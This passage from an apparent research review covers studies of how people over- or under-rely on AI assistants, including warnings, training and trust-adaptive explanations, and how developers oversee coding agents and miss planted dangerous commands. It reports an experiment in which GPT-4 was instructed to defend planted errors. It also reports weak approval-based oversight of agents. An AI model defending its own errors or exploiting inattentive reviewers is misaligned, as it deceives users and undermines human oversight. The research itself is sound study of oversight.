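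Liu and colleagues studied what people do while they work with an assistant, instead of looking only at the final answer. They asked 77 people to complete three kinds of task with GPT-4: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The assistant's answers contained planted errors, which it defended if participants questioned them. Software recorded mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and the researchers looked for patterns in stretches of 10 to 60 seconds. Five patterns distinguished people who kept more of the errors from people who kept fewer:

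- When planning the trip, people who over-relied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- People who relied less often read the task closely at the start, before turning to the assistant.
- In the ranking task, people who over-relied went back to the assistant for each item. Others read its answer and then ranked the items on their own.
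- When writing the summary, people who over-relied scrolled roughly through the page and pasted long passages. Others went to particular places and changed the wording.
- Some people who over-relied paused before questioning the assistant, then accepted its answer anyway.

Only nine people showed the last pattern, but it illustrates how users can doubt an answer and still fail to check it successfully. These participants seem to have acted on their doubts, but their check failed because they asked the same model that had made the error, and it had been instructed to defend its answer.

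Liu and colleagues interpret much of the copying as fast, intuitive thinking, but the recordings don't establish this. For the trip and the article, they measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors in the final text, so someone who pasted whole paragraphs would score higher almost automatically, whether or not they had deliberated. Participants also had 15 minutes per task, so some may have pasted quickly because they were short of time. The researchers had also warned them that their pay might be reduced if they didn't use the assistant.

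Liu and colleagues didn't measure what participants expected of the assistant before they began, so the patterns can't show whether high expectations led to the copying. Researchers could ask participants to predict how well the assistant will perform, then record the same actions. That would show whether people who expect more skip the initial reading, or read just as carefully but fail to notice the errors.

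### Expectations that survive experience

Most of these studies lasted a single session. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced software developers for their expectations first, then followed their work from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. During the study they completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

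Before each task, a developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. At the end of the study, the developers estimated how much AI had affected their speed. The researchers also asked experts to predict the result.

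| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Prediction by economics experts | −39% |
| Prediction by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

Developers expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. Afterwards, they believed such a task had taken 80 minutes with AI, when it had actually taken 119. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

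Months of experience gave the developers only weak evidence about whether AI saved them time, which helps explain why their view changed so little. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so no one saw how long the alternative would have taken. Even with all 246 tasks, the measured slowdown had a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, a margin of about ±18 points. A typical developer completed about 15 tasks, one-sixteenth of the data, which would make the margin about four times as wide, or roughly ±74 points. Even a developer who remembered exactly how long every task took could not have distinguished a 19% slowdown from a 24% saving.

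A Bayesian with so little evidence would also have kept roughly the same estimate. The developers could usually tell whether a piece of code worked, but not whether asking the AI for it had saved time. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, participants saw after each item whether the AI had been right.

The developers may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. Some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, but the researchers found no clear evidence on whether developers were giving up speed to make their work easier.

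If the measurement is right, the developers over-relied on the AI by using it on tasks they would have finished sooner without it. This is different from accepting wrong answers. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI as one of five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown, but they could not test this directly because they did not manipulate expectations.

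The 19% slowdown applied to early-2025 tools on large projects that the developers knew well, and it no longer shows how AI affects programmers' speed. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time AI saves.

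Developers' expectations of AI had caused much of the problem. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. The experiment was therefore missing both the developers who expected most from AI and the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

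By late 2025, developers' forecasts of how much time AI would save them may have been somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks for which developers had forecast a substantial saving, compared with 6% across all tasks.

Later evidence points to larger gains, but much of it relies on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that this was because the staff knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured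 speed, although their work may also have differed. If METR is right, reading about other people's errors changed the staff's estimates, even though the original developers' own experience had not changed theirs.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The 24% time saving that developers forecast in early 2025 was too optimistic for their tools at the time, but a gain like this would make it too low for some programmers a year later.

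## Which ways of setting expectations improve reliance

Reading about other people's mistaken forecasts may have made METR's staff more cautious about how much AI speeds up their work. Caution improves reliance only if people apply it more to wrong outputs than to right ones.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts some of its answers and reverses the rest. The table compares how this user does with no warning and with each of two hypothetical warnings. The first warning makes the user accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, and the second helps the user spot errors.

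| | No warning | First warning | Second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 55 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Final answers right (of 100) | 80 | 69 | 86 |

Both warnings halve the number of wrong answers the user accepts. But the first also makes the user reject 17 more correct answers, so it reduces over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The first warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. An experimenter who counted only accepted errors would think the two warnings equally good.

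### Describing a system's limits before use

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tried to prepare people for an assistant that often failed. They built a mock email inbox in which the assistant highlighted sentences requesting a meeting, and clicking a highlight added the meeting to a calendar. In pretests, people expected such an assistant to work about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so it would disappoint most users.

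Two studies, with 150 and 400 participants, examined expectations of an assistant that highlights sentences containing requests. They tested three ways of adjusting expectations beforehand: stating the assistant's accuracy, giving examples of how it recognised requests, and letting people adjust how readily it highlighted a sentence. They also compared two versions of the assistant, one that made few mistaken highlights but missed many requests, and one that missed few requests but highlighted many sentences by mistake. People were less willing to accept the version that missed requests, but adjusting their expectations beforehand made them more satisfied with it and more willing to use it.

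These results fit expectation confirmation theory, since people who expect less have less reason to be disappointed. They provide little evidence of whether people relied on the right outputs. Wrongly highlighted sentences were easy to catch, because anyone who reads an email can see whether a sentence proposes a meeting. If an assistant is wrong half the time, making people more willing to use it is an improvement only if it still saves them effort.

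The two versions also show a weakness of accuracy figures, which don't distinguish between types of error. Both versions are "50% accurate", but users of one need to watch for missed requests, while users of the other need to ignore false highlights. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people preferred the false highlights because they were easier to correct than missed meetings, which users have to enter by typing in the date and time.

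Two German driving-simulator experiments, published in 2019, tested a more specific kind of information. In the second, 47 people supervised a car that drove itself along a motorway while they played a game on a tablet. About half learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and make the car pull over and stop. This group also practised such a stop. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. During the drive, the car then malfunctioned for some people in each group.

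Average trust among participants who had not heard the explanation fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a 7-point scale after the malfunction, then returned to about 5.6 by the next measurement. Among those who had heard it, trust went from 5.8 to 5.7. The explanation did not detectably lower trust before the drive, so the researchers concluded that being honest about a system's limits can protect trust with little downside.

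The evidence for this protection is weak. Only 11 people in one group and 12 in the other experienced the malfunction, and the researchers tested whether trust fell within each group instead of comparing the two falls. Everyone in the first experiment had practised an unexplained malfunction, but trust still fell from 5.7 to 5.1 when another occurred. So if the explanation did protect trust, it was probably because people knew the cause and not just because they had practised.

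Both experiments measured trust, not reliance. A driver who knows about white lorries could better tell safe moments from risky ones and look up from the game when overtaking one, but nobody tested whether drivers did this.

Experiments that recorded behaviour had mixed results. Pilots in Wickens, Helleberg and Xu's 2002 study relied on automation more steadily after errors if they knew it was imperfect, and explaining errors increased reliance in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments. But students in Mayer and colleagues' warehouse experiment relied on automation least when they knew what errors to expect. Steadier or greater reliance helps only if the automation is reliable enough to justify it, and none of these experiments established that telling people about its limits made their reliance more selective.

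### General warnings

Chat assistants usually come with a notice that they can make mistakes. Such a notice is easy to add, but users can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a stronger version with 131 people in Germany. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, and the others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Each person first classified 216 images alone, then did so again at least a day later with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, then 90% again.

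All participants read that the AI was very good but could make errors. One group was also told that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide case by case. These extra instructions did not help. The AI's advice raised participants' sensitivity in classifying the images by 0.85 in the group that received them and 0.89 in the other, and the margins of error overlapped.

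The abstract states that the instruction worsened performance, but the detailed results suggest it made almost no difference. When the AI disagreed with a participant's earlier answer and was right, both groups switched to its answer 74% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the sceptical group switched 34% of the time and the other group 35%. Both groups were therefore about equally able to tell good advice from bad, with a sensitivity of about 1.05. The only detectable harm was that correct advice improved the sceptical group's classifications slightly less.

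Participants' own levels of trust showed a clearer trade-off. Those who trusted the AI more gained more from its correct advice (correlation 0.38) and lost more from its wrong advice (−0.39). Raising or lowering everyone's trust would therefore probably help with one kind of advice and hurt with the other.

A notice attached to each answer did better in one experiment with a language model. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a test with 400 US adults, who answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice that GPT-4o had written, then answered again. The researchers showed good and bad advice equally often and compared four versions of it:

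- The control group saw a recommendation with an explanation.
- The second group saw the same text followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.
- The third group saw highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out for themselves.

The table shows how often people adopted advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. The last two columns are calculated from these rates using the signal-detection formulas in the first section.

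| Version of the advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | +0.1 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder did so without reducing the use of good advice. Highlighting mostly made people accept less advice. This would do more harm with an assistant that was usually right. Suppose the assistant disagreed with users 100 times and was right in 90 of them. At the rates in the table, highlighting would lead users to reject about 13 more pieces of good advice and about 2 more pieces of bad advice.

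The reminder's advantage is uncertain. The published p-value for its effect on appropriate reliance is 0.04, but the tests appear to be one-sided, since the paper reports a p-value of 0.5 for two identical rates elsewhere in the results. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The four groups also did not differ detectably in final accuracy.

The reminder also had no clear benefit for the jars. Leaving out the final number unhelpfully made people less likely to move towards any advice, good or bad. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share for bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Sensitivity stayed at about 0.3, as with the first warning in the invented example. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, people who weren't shown the final number also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did. The reminder added little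 time, and highlighting was in between.

Two randomised tests of warnings had less encouraging results. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing a diagnosis, students read an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. Those who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw none.

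The researchers suggest that students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. However, the margin of error is wide. Given the rate without a warning, the true rate with one could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so there was no wrong advice to reject, and the experiment could show whether a warning reduces acceptance in general but not whether it improves judgment. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it may mean that some students thought harder without changing their answer.

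Blanchard and colleagues describe a second test, in which researchers tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false content it had produced. This lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce how much the specific false claims influenced their reasoning.

One explanation for the mixed results is that a warning can persuade people to check but can't give them a way to do it. Rereading a logic question may reveal the flaw in an argument, but looking again at a jar of beans or a realistic face may reveal nothing new. In the earlier formula, a warning raises the share of outputs that people check (v) but leaves the chance that a check finds an error (d) unchanged. If so, warnings should work best where checking is easy and people hadn't bothered to do it, but no experiment has yet varied both the warning and the ease of checking.

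### Experiencing failures in training

Trainers can also let people see a system fail before they depend on it. An experiment published in 2008 tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. The researchers exposed some participants to rare failures of the aid during training. They then measured checking by recording how much of the available information each person looked at before acting on a diagnosis.

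People who had experienced failures checked more, but still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. This pattern is stronger evidence of complacency than a missed error alone.

The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar simulation with another 24 people. The aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the alarm did not sound, while the others only learned that failures might occur.

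Experiencing these misses made people check the alarm function more, and they overlooked fewer faults when it later failed to warn them. But it did not make them check the diagnoses more or follow fewer wrong ones. They showed the functional specificity that Lee and See describe, learning that the alarm could miss faults without concluding that the whole aid was unreliable. This is sensible if the two functions fail independently, but it means trainers have to demonstrate every type of failure they want people to catch.

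*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the experiments on failures if "prevent" means "eliminate", but harder to reconcile with Skitka's finding that people followed fewer wrong directions after learning about the two kinds of error. Training can evidently reduce the problem in some circumstances, but trained people still make many of the same mistakes.

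Failure training can also make people too cautious. If a trainee starts with the 90% accuracy estimate from the earlier Bayesian example, one failure raises their expected error rate from 10% to 18%. If the system errs only 1% of the time and checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5%, the trainee will waste effort on checks until their estimate falls below 5%. A trainer could avoid this by stating how often such failures happen.

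These experiments used process-control aids, and their results may not carry over to language models, which make many more kinds of errors. A trainer can demonstrate an alarm failing to sound, but a chat assistant might invent a reference, omit a step or misread a table. Qazi and colleagues' trial of physicians trained in AI doesn't settle whether training helps, because it had no untrained group. A useful test would show users several real errors by an assistant, then measure whether they catch new errors, both of the types they were shown and of other types.

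### Adjusting the assistant to the user's trust

Warnings and training give everyone the same message. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead adapted an AI assistant to each user's current trust, showing reasons to accept its answer when trust was low and reasons to doubt it when trust was high.

For each of 30 problems, each participant answered alone, saw the assistant's answer with a confidence figure, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the assistant to help with the task. Because this rating was about future help with the same task, it was close to a measure of how well they expected the assistant to perform, updated after each problem.

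Without help, graduates answered 67% of school science questions correctly, and doctors correctly diagnosed 74% of patients from written symptoms. In most of the experiments, the assistant was a simulation whose accuracy the researchers controlled. One version was right 71% of the time. Another, which only the graduates used, was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

In a preliminary study, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore wanted to treat trusting and distrusting users differently.

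In the main experiments, the assistant gave a supporting explanation when the user's trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. A counter-explanation might say that a diagnosis of bronchitis was likely but certain symptoms suggested something else. The researchers compared users of this assistant with users who saw only the answer and the confidence figure, and counted cases where the user and the assistant had initially disagreed.

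| When the assistant intervened | Change in the targeted error | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust low, supporting explanation | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Up 10–19% |
| Trust high, counter-explanation | Over-reliance down 10–23% | Up 8–20% |

Srinivasan and Thomason also added the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance together. The sum is a better test of whether people are telling right advice from wrong, because simply accepting less advice lowers over-reliance but raises under-reliance. The combined rate fell by 9–38% with supporting explanations and by 19–36% with counter-explanations.

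One experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to help 60 people with the science questions. At moments of low or high trust, final accuracy was 67.8% with the adjustments and 58.4% without them. When trust was low, under-reliance was 44% with the adjustments and 65% without them. When trust was high, over-reliance was 42% with them and 56% without. Across both, users accepted right advice more often than wrong advice by 32 percentage points with the adjustments and 17 points without them.

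This is the best evidence in this section of a method that makes people more selective, but the comparison has a flaw. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, then compared only the decisions those people made when their trust was low or high. The adjustments could change later trust. If a good explanation restored a moderate sceptic's trust, for example, that person's later decisions would no longer be in the low-trust set, and more of the remaining decisions would come from stubborn sceptics. The groups might then no longer be comparable. Counter-explanations produced smaller gains when measured across all disagreements, whatever the user's trust.

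The explanations may not account for all of the benefit. Users who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so they also had more time to think. In a separate experiment on the science questions, a 10-second pause after the advice appeared, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. A 10-second message saying that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice to people with low trust, did not reduce under-reliance. So a pause might explain some of the benefit at high trust, but people with low trust apparently need a reason to reconsider.

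Giving explanations selectively also takes less time than always giving them, and it worked better. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation with every diagnosis were less accurate than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always got explanations saw many misleading ones and so trusted explanations less.

This method would be hard to use in an ordinary assistant because it requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the assistant. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of the interaction, such as the assistant's recent accuracy, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Asking users to rate their trust after every answer would be tiresome. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, which kept their trust tied to the assistant's real performance. Few users of a chat assistant get such feedback.

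High trust in an assistant can be justified. If an assistant is right 99% of the time and its user 70%, a counter-explanation is more likely to make the user reject a correct answer than a wrong one. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future assistants should respond to the gap between the user's trust and the assistant's capability, instead of treating any trust rating above 8 as too high.

### Accuracy figures for the task at hand

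An assistant that can't measure its user's trust could still state its accuracy on the task at hand. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on one task, 60% on a second and 30% on a third, while a user is right 65% of the time on all three. A user who knows only the assistant's overall accuracy, 60%, does best by working alone and getting 65% right. With separate figures, the user would hand over the first task and keep the other two, raising the average to 73%. Changing the overall figure can't lead the user to hand over only the first task, because it shifts expectations for all three together. Users seem to need separate figures, since Biswas and colleagues' participants could not tell beforehand which tasks the assistant would do well.

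But an accuracy figure for a whole task doesn't show which answers are wrong. A user who accepts every answer on the 90% task also accepts every error. To catch those errors, users need a cue that varies from answer to answer, such as the confidence figure in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. In the accurate version, answers with 85% confidence were right about 85% of the time. Suppose a doctor is right 74% of the time, regardless of the assistant's confidence, and follows the assistant only when its confidence is above 74%. Since the confidence figures were spread evenly from 50% to 95%, the doctor would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than either could do alone.

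Such a cue must be accurate, and people must understand it. The highlighting in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* marked words that the model had been unlikely to choose, rather than claims that were likely to be false. A model may give a word in a true sentence a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, yet give a false date a high one. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain" but not how the system chose which words to mark. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group rated ordinary advice, and their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on it than after right ones.

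Stated accuracy changed how often people followed a model in Yin and colleagues' experiments, so giving users a separate accuracy figure for each task would probably affect their behaviour. To find out whether this improves reliance, researchers could give one group an overall figure and another group the separate figures, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. Broad task categories could still mislead users, since an assistant might be 90% accurate at travel planning overall but much worse at opening hours. A figure measured on one version of a model may also be wrong for the next.

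### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these experiments took place in one or two sessions. The typical participant in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* finished in under ten minutes and saw the reminder only four times, whereas a regular user of a chat assistant may see the same reminder thousands of times. The paper warns that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer, as they do with frequent false alarms, and suggests showing it only when errors are especially likely.

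The effects of initial information can last beyond a single session. Participants in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's study who heard too low a figure for their aid still underestimated it four days later. In Mayer and colleagues' warehouse experiment, however, the aid's actual errors came to matter much more than its description. A misleading figure can therefore persist despite experience that should correct it, and an accurate one may gradually lose influence on what people do.

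The effect of experiencing a failure should also fade as successes accumulate. In the Bayesian example, a trainee who has seen one failure needs 29 successes in a row, instead of 10, before checking no longer seems worthwhile. Someone who uses an assistant 30 times a day would reach that number on the first day. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was their first or second failure. They report in *Misuse of automation* that failures affected people more than the length of time did. If so, users may stay cautious for longer than the formula predicts, but a single demonstration on the first day is unlikely to keep anyone checking for a year.

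## What expectations mean for people assigned to oversee AI

A traveller who checks the opening hours an AI assistant gives spends time on the check and also bears the consequences if the hours are wrong. Someone assigned to review an AI system's work also spends time checking, but a job applicant or a patient may suffer most of the harm from a missed error. Under the checking formula given earlier, reviewers who counted only their own time and losses would therefore check too little, even if they knew the exact error rate. A user can also do well by accepting everything from a very accurate system, but a reviewer who does this adds nothing because they catch none of its errors.

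### How a better system can let more errors through

The share of outputs that are wrong and still pass review is

passed errors = AI's error rate × reviewer's miss rate

Suppose an AI gets 10% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, so 4% of all outputs are errors the reviewer misses. A new version gets only 5% wrong, but the reviewer has become so confident in it that they catch just 10% of the errors. The reviewer now misses errors in 4.5% of all outputs, so more errors get through even though the AI is more accurate.

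A more accurate AI lets more errors through only if the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the AI's error rate falls. In this example, the error rate halved and the miss rate rose 2.25 times, from 40% to 90%. If the reviewer had still caught a quarter of the errors, only 3.75% of outputs would have been errors that passed review, compared with 4% before. Because the miss rate can't exceed 100%, a new version with an error rate below 4% would let fewer errors through than the old one even if nobody reviewed it. For the same reason, halving the error rate can't make things worse if the reviewer was already missing more than half of the errors.

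A falling catch rate doesn't prove that the reviewer has become careless. Suppose 60 of the old version's 100 errors were obvious and 40 were subtle, and the reviewer caught only the obvious ones. If the new version makes only 10 obvious errors but the same 40 subtle ones, the reviewer catches 10 of 50. The catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, although the reviewer is just as careful and misses the same 40 errors.

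### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how better AI could lead to worse decisions. A person sees a machine's signal about a job candidate and can either act on it or make an effort to find out the truth, which the model assumes always succeeds. As the machine becomes more precise, its signal more often seems good enough to act on, but it is sometimes wrong. People therefore make mistakes when the machine is good but imperfect. They make none when it is useless, because they always investigate, or when it is perfect, because its signal is always right.

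To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, who each judged whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

One group had no AI. The others read, accurately, that their AI tool's recommendations had been correct in more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, using the AI for eight of them, then judged 32 more without feedback. The table shows results, calculated from the published estimates, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

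| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks to open information | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, though they did not open detectably more information. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have slowed people down, rather than the better one speeding them up.

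Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI. But the accuracy of their interview decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence was stronger on a 10-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence in each decision. That score averaged about 7.4 with the weaker AI and 7.2 with the better one (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

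The agreement and accuracy figures together imply that recruiters with the 85% AI accepted about 48% of its wrong recommendations, so about 7% of all their decisions repeated an AI error. Recruiters with the 75% AI must have accepted only about 5% of its wrong recommendations, so about 1% of all their decisions repeated an error. This pattern looks like an extreme version of the invented case. The two groups' accuracy was nearly equal because recruiters with the weaker AI also overruled more correct recommendations (23% of all decisions, compared with 18%).

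The 5% figure is hard to believe, though. Recruiters who ignored the 75%-accurate AI and were right 72% of the time would still agree with it about 61% of the time, if their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes. The actual recruiters agreed with it less often than that, so they would have to be remarkably good at spotting its errors. The published agreement rate may therefore be misleading.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done far better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74% by overruling it. On this task, they needed either to trust it more or to recognise its errors better. Collins also notes that the descriptions differed in more than the percentage. The better AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes", so the experiment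 can't show which words or numbers mattered. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort.

The description probably mattered more than the practice, because in eight applications the two AIs would have been right about 6.8 and 6 times on average, a difference few recruiters could have noticed. The difference in time is therefore some evidence that a lower stated accuracy makes reviewers take longer, but there is little evidence that it improves their decisions.

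### Approving, watching and interrupting agents

A recruiter reviews one recommendation at a time, but someone overseeing an AI agent must also decide what to review, because the agent takes many actions during a long task, such as editing files and running commands. They can approve each action in advance, watch and interrupt, or inspect the finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how software developers combine such practices and change the mix over time, starting when they configure the agent and plan the work. According to *Hedwig* (2026), developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for some time.

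Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how oversight differs with experience among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

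Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and watch for problems instead. It also gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting that requires approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

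The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watching than it seems. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about 12 actions per prompt when users showed expert knowledge of the task, compared with five for novices. If experienced users resemble those experts and new users resemble the novices, experienced users interrupt more often per turn but less often per action, at about 0.75 times per 100 actions compared with once per 100 for new users.

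Requiring people to approve every action does not guarantee that they review each one carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of its plans. These rates don't establish whether users were paying attention, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless, and people may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because they found an error. To test their attention, the company had a research vendor replace one permission request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

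Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with automated review. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Even so, they missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that many of them were approving requests without reading them. When review is this weak, the passed-error formula implies that if an agent proposed 20% fewer dangerous commands, fewer would get through even if people stopped reviewing altogether.

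*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that they were moving from approval to other kinds of oversight. Those who gave agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review, but were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The developers were reporting their own habits, but their answers show that careful oversight of one part of an agent's work need not extend to another.

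There is some support for watching. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching may work well when a misunderstanding develops over several minutes, but it works less well when a command can delete a database in a second.

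People who approve fewer of an AI agent's steps may have become complacent, sensibly switched to watching the agent and interrupting when needed, or both. Counts of approvals and interruptions can't distinguish these explanations because they don't measure how many errors people caught. A researcher could plant errors in agents' work, have some people approve each step and others watch, and compare how many errors each group catches, counting reversible and irreversible errors separately.

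Requests for approval would probably also work better if they were rarer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible. If only those actions can do lasting harm, asking about them instead of every action would make harmful requests 125 times as common among the requests people see. That should reduce both fatigue and the tendency to miss rare errors.

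### What the EU requires of oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Article 14 requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a possible tendency to trust the output automatically or too much.

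These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. They will apply to high-risk AI built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation.

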